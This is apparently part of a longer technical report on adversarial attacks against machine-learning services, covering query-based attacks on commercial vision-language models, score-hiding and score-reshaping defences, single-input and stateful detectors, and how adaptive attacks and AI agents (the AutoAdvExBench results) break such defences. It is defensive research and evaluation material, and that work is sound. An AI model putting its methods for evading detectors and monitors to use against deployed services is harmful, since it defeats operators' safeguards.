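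General-purpose models that accept images usually reply in text, without class scores. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests whether these replies can still guide an attack. The attack probes an image with masks, using three queries per mask plus one extra. With 40 masks, or 121 queries, it succeeded on 97 percent of images against GPT-5, 85 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The queries cost between $0.15 and $0.21 per image. Doubling the number of masks added at most two percentage points. An older attack given the same number of queries succeeded on at most 2 percent of images, so the gain came from using the replies better.

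The same work describes a version that sends all 121 probing queries to Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the attacker's computer. The target's provider receives none of these queries, so it can't detect the search.

Transfer attacks have also worked against commercial services. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests on the image-labeling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The four services averaged 60 percent accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 23 percent on images altered with a method from 2023, and the paper's own method reduced it further. The services made many errors on this task even without an attack, with Tencent's labeling only 47 percent of the unaltered images correctly.

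*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a smaller test on Baidu's service with 60 images, all altered using an Inception-v3 model as the stand-in. Its method beat the others by at least 5 percentage points, but that is a margin of only three images, which is too few to rank similar methods. The test does support the claim that images altered using a freely available model can fool a commercial one.

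Ordinary image processing weakens some attacks. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran four score-based attacks on a model of their own to make it mistake cats for dogs, then saved the altered images as JPEG files, as many websites do. JPEG compression removes fine detail, including much of what an attacker has added. For two of the attacks, only 1 to 2 percent of the images kept almost all of their effect. For the other two, which make coarser changes, 15 and 19 percent did. An attacker who develops the images by querying the live service avoids part of this problem, because the replies already reflect any compression the service applies.

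Rate limits hinder a long search much more than a short one. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports a limit of 20 requests a minute on the free version of Microsoft's Azure Face. At that pace, 11,550 queries would take nearly ten hours and 20 would take one minute. The section "Detecting an attack from a series of requests" covers such limits and ways to detect a search in progress.

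### Rounding scores, hiding them and adding noise

A provider can make its API responses less useful to attackers by including less information, which ATLAS calls passive AI output obfuscation. PromptRiskDB reproduces suggestions such as returning fewer results, using broader classes and reducing the precision of numbers. According to ATLAS, such measures can also make it harder to train an accurate copy of the model. These are recommendations, and measurements of the effect of rounding alone are hard to find.

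The two-input model shows the weakness of rounding. The scores 0.7311, 0.7350 and 0.7291 all round to 0.7 at one decimal place, so the thief learns nothing from small steps. But raising *a* by 0.5 gives 0.9 and raising *b* by 0.5 gives 0.6, so the thief knows the direction again.

Rounding also creates extra boundaries for the thief to search for. The displayed score changes from 0.7 to 0.8 when the true score reaches 0.75, which happens if the thief raises *a* by 0.05 or lowers *b* by 0.10. The thief can find both points by halving, as with labels, and compare the distances. The nearest point where the label flips is ten times as far away in *a*. A rounded score gives the thief less information than an exact score but more than a label.

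How much rounding harms honest users depends on where their scores lie. A shop loses little when a payment's score is rounded from 0.82 to 0.8, but most payments are honest and get low scores. Rounding to one decimal place turns both 0.01 and 0.04 into 0.0, although the second payment is four times as risky as the first.

Random noise has a similar weakness, because it hides small changes in the score but not large ones. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score, a change of 0.0039 is lost in it. But a step of 0.5 in *a* changes the score by 0.15, about twice the typical error when comparing two noisy readings, so one reading of each order will usually show whether the score rose or fell. If the service generates new noise for every query, the thief can also repeat a query and average the answers.

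A defender can instead add noise to the input before it reaches the model. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a classifier of small pictures. After a score-based attack with up to 2,500 queries per picture, the model with added noise was still right 49 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the undefended one. When there was no attack, the noise reduced accuracy from 94.8 to 91.1 percent.

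A provider can go further and return only the top label. Chen and colleagues' 2022 results support this. At one level of permitted change to the pictures, a label-only attack with 2,500 queries per picture left the undefended model's accuracy at 94.1 percent, while a score-based attack reduced it to 0.3 percent.

That advantage has since shrunk. With up to 3,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' label-only attack fooled a standard classifier of everyday photographs on every image tested. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran a strong score-based attack with up to 2,500 queries and the same limit of 5 percent per pixel, and it fooled a similar classifier on 98.4 percent of images. An attacker able to make a few thousand queries would have gained almost nothing from seeing the scores. The two experiments used different models and test images, so they don't show how much scores still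 help with only ten or fifty queries.

Returning only labels is worse for honest users than rounding the scores. A shop could no longer choose its own threshold, send borderline orders to a person, or compare the score with a second provider's. Panebianco and colleagues note that many image services publish scores for their top labels. This is likely to continue because, according to Chen and colleagues, a model in real use needs to indicate when it may be wrong.

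### Scores reshaped to mislead a search

Chen and colleagues tried to keep the scores useful to customers while making them misleading to attackers. Their defence acts on the margin, the top label's raw class score minus the runner-up's. The label flips when the margin reaches zero, so a typical score-based attack makes a change, checks the margin and keeps the change if the margin has shrunk.

The defence divides possible margins into intervals six units wide and reverses the order within each one. A true margin of 5 is reported as 1, 4 as 2, and 1 as 5. As the attacker approaches the point where the label flips, the reported margin grows, so the attacker discards the changes that were working. The reported margin stays above zero, so the label does not change.

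To protect honest users, the defence also adjusts all the class scores together, so that the margin misleads attackers but the confidence in the top label stays close to a calibrated value. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct.

The table shows results on small images in ten classes, under a score-based attack with up to 2,500 queries per image. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The second-to-last row is the robustness method from the earlier comparison of fraud defences.

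| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| Noise added to inputs | 91.1% | 49.2% | 6.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 67.4% | 11.0 |
| Reshaped scores | 94.8% | 80.6% | 2.5 |

Reshaping did best on every measure. It also helped, though less, against an attack that trained substitute models on the target's answers, leaving accuracy at 49.6 percent. The improvement in calibration comes mostly from a standard correction, which a provider could apply without reshaping and without misleading anyone.

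Chen and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who knew about it. An attacker who kept the changes that increased the reported margin, instead of those that reduced it, lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 57.3 percent within 100 queries. They then designed a smoother version of the defence, in which the reported margin rises and falls like a wave. With this version, accuracy stayed at 76.4 percent under the same attack.

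Four years later, Fu and colleagues got past both versions with a simple adaptive attack. Their attacker reduces the margin until progress stops, then tries increasing it, and keeps alternating. This works because any smooth stretch of the reported margin that misleads an attacker moving in one direction helps an attacker moving in the other. On a classifier of everyday photographs, with up to 2,500 queries, the original defence kept accuracy at 73.4 percent against an ordinary attack but only 22.2 percent against the alternating one. Accuracy with the wave version fell from 52.4 to 36.8 percent. Both were still better than no defence, which left accuracy at 1.6 percent.

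Fu and colleagues propose a replacement that cuts the reported margin into many short pieces and alternates between two rules from one piece to the next. A smaller reported margin can then mean that the attack is getting either closer to success or further from it. With this defence, the same classifier kept 60.9 percent accuracy under the most damaging of their four search tactics. They also prove that an ordinary search is very unlikely to succeed against a randomised version, even with unlimited queries, if small steps change the class scores only slightly. The proof does not cover every adaptive attack. Fu and colleagues chose the four tactics themselves, as Chen and colleagues had chosen theirs, so an outsider may find a more effective attack.

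These defences could harm the shop in the running example. With only two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin, so a provider cannot misreport one and keep the other accurate. The camera order had a margin of 2.44 in favour of "legitimate", which gave a fraud score of 0.08. Suppose a second order had a margin of 2.54 and a true score of 0.07. With the settings that Fu and colleagues used, the service would report 0.03 for the first order and 0.26 for the second. The two orders are nearly identical, but the slightly safer one would appear almost nine times as risky. Both would keep the label "legitimate", so a shop that acted only on the label would not be affected.

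Both groups tested image classifiers with many classes, which leave more room to hide the distortion. Even for these classifiers, a low average calibration error does not guarantee that individual scores are in the right order, so a customer who reviews the least confident predictions first could review the wrong ones. Fu and colleagues recommend stronger distortion only where exact scores matter less.

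### Attacks that need no scores

Neither defence moves the decision boundary, so a label-only attack works as well as it did before. Fu and colleagues say their defence neither helps nor harms in that setting. Chen and colleagues also exclude label-only and transfer attacks, because they consider them infeasible or inefficient in the real world. That was fair for the label-only attack they tested in 2022, but it no longer holds for image services, where an attack can succeed with 20 labels.

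OWASP says hiding confidence scores does not help if the attacker can use the same model or a similar one. So the benefit of hiding scores depends partly on what other people have published. A bank's fraud model, trained on private payment data, is harder to imitate than a classifier of everyday photographs, for which good substitutes are free to download.

A provider that rounds or hides its scores can still expect a label-only search to appear in its logs as a series of related requests. A transfer attack may leave no such series, because the provider might receive only the finished input. The provider would then have to judge the input from that one request and the model's answer. "Detecting an attack from a single prediction" discusses this case.

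## Detecting an attack from a single prediction

A provider that can't compare a request with earlier ones (see "Detecting an attack from a series of requests") has to look for signs of manipulation in a single input and its answer. It can check how confident the model is, whether the answer stays the same when the input is simplified, whether other models agree, and whether the calculations inside the model look normal. If the evidence is weak, the service can abstain, or decline to answer.

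Most of these checks need more than the response.

| Check | What it needs besides the response |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Nothing, if the response includes a confidence score |
| Simplified input | The input and at least one more query |
| Disagreement between models | The input and another model |
| Activation-based detector | The input and the model's internals |
| Abstention | Whatever the other checks need |

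A customer who sees only the response can therefore do little more than set a confidence threshold and abstain below it. If the provider hides its scores to hinder attackers, the customer can't do even that. The shop wrote the request, so it can also pay for a second query with a simplified order or ask a second provider. Usually only the provider can read the model's internals.

Researchers have tested these checks mostly on images. None of the detector tests in this section used payments, though one used malware.

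### Confidence thresholds

The simplest check holds any prediction whose highest confidence score is below a set limit. With a limit of 0.9, the camera order passes, because a fraud score of 0.08 means a confidence of 0.92 in "legitimate". The check would hold an order with a fraud score of 0.49, because the confidence in "legitimate" is only 0.51. The limit would stop a thief who quits searching as soon as the label flips, as the thief did with the two-input model.

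The thief can get past the limit by searching a little longer. In the two-input model, an order with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2.44 gets a fraud score of 0.08. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used an attack with a setting for exactly this purpose. The attack looks for an altered input *x*′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* · max(*Z*other − *Z*target, −*κ*)

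The first term is the squared size of the change from the original input *x*. In the second, *Z*target is the raw class score of the label the attacker wants, and *Z*other is the highest score among the other labels. This term falls as *Z*target rises relative to *Z*other, and stops falling once *Z*target exceeds *Z*other by *κ*. The constant *c* balances keeping the change small against getting the wanted label. With *κ* = 0, the attack stops when the label has barely flipped. In the fraud model, *κ* = 2.44 would produce the score of 0.08.

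Measurements on images suggest that this weakness is serious. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran nine attacks on a classifier of everyday photographs, tuning them for high confidence where they could. The model's average confidence was 75 percent on unaltered photographs and higher on the altered images from eight of the nine attacks. For one attack, the average was 99.7 percent. A minimum confidence high enough to reject that attack's images would also reject many unaltered photographs.

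A confidence limit still catches some attacks. On one set of small pictures, unaltered images had an average confidence of 92 percent, while images altered by one older attack had only about 40 percent. The limit takes almost no effort to apply, so it is reasonable to keep as a filter for careless attackers. It is useless against someone who alters the response in transit, since that person can write in any confidence score.

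### Comparing the answer on a simplified input

Many adversarial examples depend on fine detail that people do not need to recognise a picture. Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which removes some of that detail and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

The check runs the model on the original image and keeps the full list of confidence scores, then runs the same model on a simplified copy. One way to simplify the image is to reduce the number of colours, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. Another is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it and so removes large changes to a few pixels.

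The distance between the two answers is the sum of the differences in confidence over all classes:

distance = Σ |*g*ᵢ(*x*) − *g*ᵢ(*s*(*x*))|

Here *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the model's confidence in class *i* for the original image, and *s*(*x*) is the simplified image. The distance is 0 if the model's confidences are the same for both images, and 2 if it assigns full confidence to one class for the original and to a different class for the simplified image. A detector that uses several simplifications flags the image if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

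Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5 percent of the legitimate images in a training sample exceeded it. This required no adversarial examples, so the thresholds do not depend on guessing which attack will be used.

The following example uses invented class scores for a photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered so that the model classifies it as a dog. Each cell gives the raw class score, then the resulting confidence score.

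| Version of the image | Dog | Cat | Fox | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 → 0.844 | 2.0 → 0.114 | 1.0 → 0.042 | |
| Fewer colours | 3.5 → 0.690 | 2.5 → 0.254 | 1.0 → 0.057 | 0.31 |
| Smoothed | 2.0 → 0.245 | 3.0 → 0.665 | 1.0 → 0.090 | 1.20 |

For the smoothed copy, the differences are 0.599 for dog, 0.551 for cat and 0.048 for fox, which add up to 1.198. The detector uses this distance because it is the larger of the two. It would flag the image at Xu and colleagues' threshold for small colour pictures (1.14), but not at their threshold for larger photographs (1.21).

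The thresholds differ because simplification also degrades unmodified images. Handwritten digits look almost the same in pure black and white, so a threshold of 0.003 was enough for them. Photographs lose information when simplified, so they need a higher threshold. The table gives the results against attackers who did not know about the detector.

| Images | Detection rate | False positive rate |
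|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between attacks. On the small colour pictures, the detector caught at least 98 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only 21 percent of those from the fast gradient sign method. That method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, much as Fok and colleagues changed the fields of card payments. Xu and colleagues suspect that its larger changes survive the simplification better. Reducing the false positive rate to 1.3 percent also lowered the overall detection rate on these pictures to 62 percent.

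Feature squeezing is harder to apply to a payment. A shop could round the $900 to the nearest thousand, but it cannot smooth a delivery address. With only two classes, the distance is twice the change in the fraud score, so a payment would exceed a threshold of 1.14 only if its score changed by more than 0.57. A fraud model would need its own threshold, set using legitimate orders.

### Attackers who plan for the simplification

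An attacker who knows about feature squeezing can look for an input that fools the model both before and after the input is simplified. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this by adding the distance between the model's two predictions to the quantity the attack minimises. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack succeeded every time against an early version of the detector.

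Xu and colleagues then repeated the attack on their final detector for handwritten digits, which had a threshold about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded on 68 percent of digits when the attacker accepted any wrong answer, and on 24 percent when the attacker wanted the least likely digit. Many of the altered digits looked obviously wrong to a person. When the researchers limited the change in each pixel to 30 percent of its range, the success rate fell to at most 1 percent.

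To make the simplification unpredictable, another version of the detector picked the brightness cutoff for turning a pixel white at random around 0.5, instead of always using 0.5. With no limit on the size of the attacker's change, this reduced the attack's success from 68 to 17 percent. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs at once raised it to 47 percent, though with even larger changes to the digits.

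These results made feature squeezing look fairly strong when the attacker had to keep the changes small. A year later, however, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion. The low success rates in the earlier test may therefore have been due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector.

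Carlini and Wagner's results on a simpler detector help explain why such defences fail. That defence blurred each image by averaging blocks of nine pixels, which corrected 80 percent of adversarial examples made without knowledge of it. But the blur is just another calculation, so Carlini and Wagner treated it as an extra first layer of the model and attacked the whole thing, with no larger changes to the images than they had needed without it.

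### Disagreement between models

A disagreement check gives the same input to several models and flags the input if their predictions differ too much. The shop does this when it queries a second fraud service.

A provider with only one neural network can make many slightly different versions of it by using dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random. The detector runs the input through, say, 30 versions and adds up how much the confidence in each class varies between runs. If every run gives the same confidences, the total is 0. If half the runs give "dog" a confidence of 1 and the other half give "cat" a confidence of 1, the variance is 0.25 for each class and the total is 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used a limit of 0.02 for handwritten digits.

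This was the hardest to beat of the ten detectors they tested. It caught 75 percent of their adversarial digits and 95 percent of their adversarial colour pictures when the attack was not designed to evade it. It still caught 60 percent of the results of their first adaptive attack, which added the disagreement to the quantity being minimised.

Carlini and Wagner then fixed a set of randomly thinned networks and searched for an image that fooled all of them. An image that fools enough versions will probably fool the next random one too, so the versions give the same wrong answer. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. The changes to colour pictures had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still could not see them. In images of digits, the changes became almost noticeable.

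The detection rate was 60 percent against the first adaptive attack but about 2 percent against a better one, so a defender who stopped testing after the first would have overestimated the defence. The defence did make attacks harder, because fooling many versions of a network is about as difficult as fooling a network the attacker cannot see.

Separate models help only if they make different mistakes, and Fok and colleagues' two fraud models mostly made the same ones. Adding more weak detectors may not help much either, as He and colleagues indicate in their subtitle, *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*.

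### Detectors that read the model's activations

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations. An activation-based detector looks for unusual patterns in these numbers. An adversarial image may look normal to a person and get a confident label, yet produce unusual activations.

One type of detector is a second neural network that takes the first network's activations as input and learns to distinguish normal images from adversarial ones. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector of this kind, it caught 99 percent of images from simple attacks. Against their own stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81 percent, with a false positive rate of 28 percent.

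The next attack targeted the classifier and the detector together, as if they were a single model with one extra class, "adversarial". It defeated the detector completely. The average change to an image rose by 34 percent but remained invisible.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of this kind on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and tested the altered images on the other. The images got past the second detector 84 percent of the time, and 98 percent of the time when the changes were somewhat larger.

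Another approach, which doesn't train on attacks, compares an input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the input if few of them are close. This works only if an altered image of a cat that the model calls a dog has activations unlike those of real dogs. But on small colour pictures, Carlini and Wagner found that in 80 percent of cases the adversarial image seemed more typical of its new label than the original image had been of its own.

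### The ten-detector study of 2017

Carlini and Wagner broke all ten of the detectors they examined, which came from seven papers published within about a year. They tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it existed, one who knew its type but not its parameters, and one who knew everything.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple data such as digits.

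One of the failed detectors relied on a quirk of its dataset. It detected adversarial digits well because they differed from unmodified digits in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the images. The digits in this dataset sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker could avoid this detector by leaving the border unchanged, and on colour pictures without such borders there was no difference to detect.

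The study is old and does not prove that later detectors fail, but its advice on testing remains useful. Carlini and Wagner recommend using the strongest known attacks, attacking the detector and the model together, and testing on more than images of handwritten digits. They also ask researchers to report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. "Output validation policies: thresholds, responses and published rules" covers the effects of false alarms at scale.

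### NeuroTrace, an activation-based detector from 2026

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on older activation-based detectors by looking at how activations in different layers relate to one another. For each input, it builds a graph of which parts of the network are active and how they connect. For an image classifier, this graph has about 2,300 points and 109,000 links. A second neural network, designed for graphs, then classifies each graph as coming from a normal or an adversarial input.

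They tested this on a classifier of small colour images with six attacks, three white-box and three black-box. For each attack, they trained a detector on 800 clean and 800 adversarial images and tested it on 200 of each.

| Attack | Access | Detection rate | False positive rate | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 97.5% | 4% | 91% |
| PGD | White-box | 99.5% | 4% | 90.5% |
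| APGD-DLR | White-box | 99% | 4% | 89% |
| Square | Black-box | 99.5% | 3.5% | 98% |
| SPSA | Black-box | 99% | 2% | 97% |
| SIA | Black-box | 100% | 2% | 99% |

The false positive rates in the fourth column are calculated from the size of the test set and the precision that Ben Hmida and colleagues report. With 200 clean images, a 1 percent rate means two false alarms, so the last column is approximate.

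The detector also worked on types of attack it had not been trained on. When trained only on black-box attacks, it caught 93 to 100 percent of white-box attacks with no false positives. When trained only on white-box attacks, it caught every black-box attack, with a false positive rate of about 3 percent. The reported percentages are consistent with a test on only 30 honest and 30 adversarial images. If so, a single image would change a rate by about 3 percentage points.

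Two malware classifiers gave even better results. The detector made no mistakes on either, but each faced only one kind of attack.

The attacks on images may have been unusually easy to detect. Ben Hmida and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 30 percent of its range, while researchers using these images usually allow about 3 percent. Larger changes probably disturb the activations more, so an attacker trying to avoid detection would use smaller ones.

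Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test attacks designed to fool the classifier and the NeuroTrace detector together, which they acknowledge and call a crucial next step. Until someone runs such attacks, the results are comparable to the 99 percent that Carlini and Wagner measured for an older activation-based detector before they designed an attack to fool it too. Carlini and Wagner also found that detectors made from a second neural network, as NeuroTrace is, were the least effective of all.

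Speed may also be a problem. Recording one image's graph took 16 to 21 seconds in measurements, though the same work elsewhere gives an estimate of 15 to 25 milliseconds. At 16 seconds per input, the method would be far too slow for a checkout. The researchers recommend it for audits and investigations after an incident.

### Abstaining when the evidence is weak

A service that abstains returns a result such as "no decision" instead of a label. It might abstain because the confidence is low, the answer changed when the input was simplified, or another model gave a different answer. It does not need to establish that anyone attacked it, which is often impossible from a single input.

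An abstention protects the customer only if the customer's software handles it properly. For example, a payment that Stripe labels "unknown" risk can go through with no risk prediction at all. A shop that has a person review undecided orders accepts a delay to avoid a possible wrong answer. If the shop accepts those orders by default, fraud becomes easier, because a thief only has to make the service abstain.

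Abstaining also makes it easy to overstate how well a system works. A service that rejected every input would never give a wrong answer, but it would be useless. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error. The system succeeds only if it answers that input correctly and either answers correctly or abstains on every altered version within a given distance.

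The definition can be used to roughly estimate a detector's overall reliability from its published error rates. In Tramèr's example, a detector for small colour images used a model that was wrong on 5 percent of honest images. The detector missed up to 19 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged up to 20 percent of honest images. Even if these errors never overlapped, the system would succeed on at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56 percent of images. Tramèr found this implied success rate surprisingly high.

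### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting an adversarial example is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Anyone with a detector that works against changes up to a certain size could use it to build a classifier that works against changes half as large.

The proof applies to any proper measure of distance, including the number of fields changed in a payment. To see how it works, suppose a thief's original order is plainly fraudulent, and someone claims that a detector is reliable against changes to up to four fields.

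1. The detector accepts the original order as a valid input and correctly labels it "fraud".
2. If the thief changes up to four fields, the detector either still answers "fraud" or rejects the order. It never accepts the order and labels it "legitimate".
3. The thief changes two fields and submits the result. If the detector accepts this order, its label is "fraud" by premise 2, and the new classifier returns that label.
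4. If the detector rejects the order, the classifier tries every version that differs from it in up to two fields, until the detector accepts one. The search cannot fail, because the original order is among those versions.
5. The accepted version differs from the submitted order in at most two fields, and the submitted order differs from the original in at most two. The accepted version is therefore at most four fields away from the original.
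6. By premise 2, the label of any accepted version within four fields is "fraud", so the classifier returns the right answer.

In general, a detector reliable up to a distance *e* gives a classifier reliable up to *e*/2. The classifier does not need the original order or a list of the fields the thief changed. It also needs no more training data than the detector did, and it is at least as accurate on unaltered inputs. But the search in step 4 could take impossibly long, because a payment can have hundreds of fields with many possible values each, and an image has far more possible neighbours.

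Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier reliable up to *e*/2 can be turned into a slow detector reliable up to *e*. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other input within *e*/2 of it.

### What the argument implies for detection claims

A very good attack detector can be used to build a very robust, though slow, classifier. Researchers had studied robust classifiers for longer and knew more about their limits, so Tramèr compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the most robust classifiers known at the time. For 12 of the 14, the claimed detection results implied a classifier more robust than any of these.

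One detector of altered colour pictures had a claimed success rate of 75 percent. The best classifier succeeded on only 30 percent of images, even though the changes were half as large. Feature squeezing, which was among the 12, had a claimed success rate of at least 67 percent on everyday photographs, compared with 54 percent for the best classifier.

Such a gap means that the detector's designers either made a breakthrough in classification without noticing or overstated their results. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several of the detectors. The claim for one detector, built for handwritten digits, was impossible on its face because it allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can make changes that large can often replace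 a 3 with a real 8.

Good detectors may still be possible despite this argument. People easily recognise slightly altered images, so robust classification is presumably possible, and so is robust detection. The argument also does not show that every published claim is wrong, since the claims for two of the 14 detectors were no stronger than the best classifiers could already support.

A gap between detectors and classifiers is suspicious only if slow classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones, which nobody has proved. If much more computing could make classifiers far more robust, a strong detector would be less surprising. Tramèr doubts this because the robustness of classifiers seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and his construction adds no data. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, results for classification and detection did match closely. The best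 classifier was right on 39 percent of small colour pictures, and the best detector succeeded on 37 percent against changes twice as large.

The proof also does not cover some attacks, such as putting a sticker on an object. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the area it covers, and that measure does not add up from one change to the next in the way step 5 requires. The proof also concerns the worst input an attacker could find, so a detector that fails this standard may still catch attackers who do not know it exists. That is useful to a shop with many unsophisticated thieves.

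### AI agents that attack published defences

Finding an effective adaptive attack has usually required an expert. In 2020, Tramèr and other researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against hidden instructions. If software could find these attacks, a provider could test its detector without waiting for an outsider to break it.

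In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measure how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. They searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 suitable ones with public code, and got the code from only 46 to run. This gave them 51 working versions of published defences for image classifiers, including detectors, robust classifiers and methods of cleaning the input. They added 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, with short, clear code.

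The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel. The defence counts as broken if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This measure needs no human judgement, but it tests only an attacker who has the source code, which few outsiders would have for a commercial service.

In the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published defences, or 21 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exercises, breaking 75 percent, but broke only 13 percent of the published defences. Most failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defended models to run in the required form and made 22 of them suitable for calculating gradients. It then completed a simple one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11.

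The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the published defences and 79 percent of the exercises, and the best combination of agents broke 37 and 87 percent.

These scores are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that designed new white-box attacks on language models. These attacks outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods they were compared with.

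Attempts are also inexpensive. An attack on one defence in the first tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so a provider could easily run an agent against its own detector before relying on it. A successful attack would reveal a real weakness, but a failed one would be weak evidence of safety, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. For example, no agent in these tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

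## Detecting an attack from a series of requests

A thief who queries the fraud service to find an order that passes has to send many nearly identical orders. If the thief uses the scores to guide the search, the scores also drift downward, as in the two-input example, where they fell from 0.73 to just under 0.5. Each order may look normal on its own, but honest customers seldom send such a series.

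Stateful detection compares a request with earlier requests instead of judging it alone. It usually has five steps:

1. The detector reduces the request to a fingerprint, a short summary that comes out similar for similar requests.
2. It stores the fingerprint in a history, which may cover one account or the whole service.
3. It measures how close the new fingerprint is to those already stored.
4. It compares the result with a threshold.
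5. If the request is too close to earlier ones, the service responds, for example by rejecting it or closing the account.

### A separate history for each account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector of this kind for small colour pictures. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to a picture and to a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 closest ones in the account's history and averages their distances from it. It raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which was set so that 0.1 percent of legitimate pictures would trigger an alarm.

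The service closes an account after an alarm, so the researchers judged the defence by how many accounts an attack used up. One label-only attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. Another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both averaged one alarm per 51 queries, which is about as fast as this detector can react because it needs 50 earlier pictures for its average. An attack that takes 20 queries, as the one by Liu and colleagues did on commercial services, would finish before the first alarm.

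Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers used query blinding, altering each query (for example, by changing its brightness) so that it looked less like the others but probably kept its label. The most effective version used a neural network trained to make altered copies that were far apart. It succeeded 76 percent of the time but still set off 97 alarms on average.

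A patient attacker could instead stop before each alarm and wait for the history to expire. If the service kept requests for 100 hours, avoiding 97 alarms would take 9,700 hours, more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 requests, the attacker could replace them by sending unrelated pictures. That would take about 970,000 requests and cost roughly $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices, compared with about $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

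### Blacklight's hashed fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the neural network with hashes and kept one history for all accounts. A hash function turns data into a number of fixed length. The same data always gives the same hash, but a tiny change gives an unrelated one. A hash of a whole picture would therefore miss near-duplicates, so Blacklight hashes many small pieces. For a small colour picture, made up of 3,072 values from 0 to 255, it works like this:

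1. Blacklight rounds the values in steps of 50. If it rounds down, 112 and 118 both become 100, and many small changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbours, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It hashes each run together with a secret random number, called a salt.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any one earlier picture.

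If an attacker changes one value enough to alter its rounded value, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change. On average, this removes about a third of one hash from the fingerprint. Without the salt, the attacker can't work out which runs supplied the 50 hashes.

A fingerprint takes up 1,600 bytes, so a million of them fit in 2 GB. Blacklight can check a new picture against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds.

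The table compares the two detectors on small colour images. The attackers continued after each alarm, and the service rejected every query that the detector flagged.

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, 2019 detector | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, using labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
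| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

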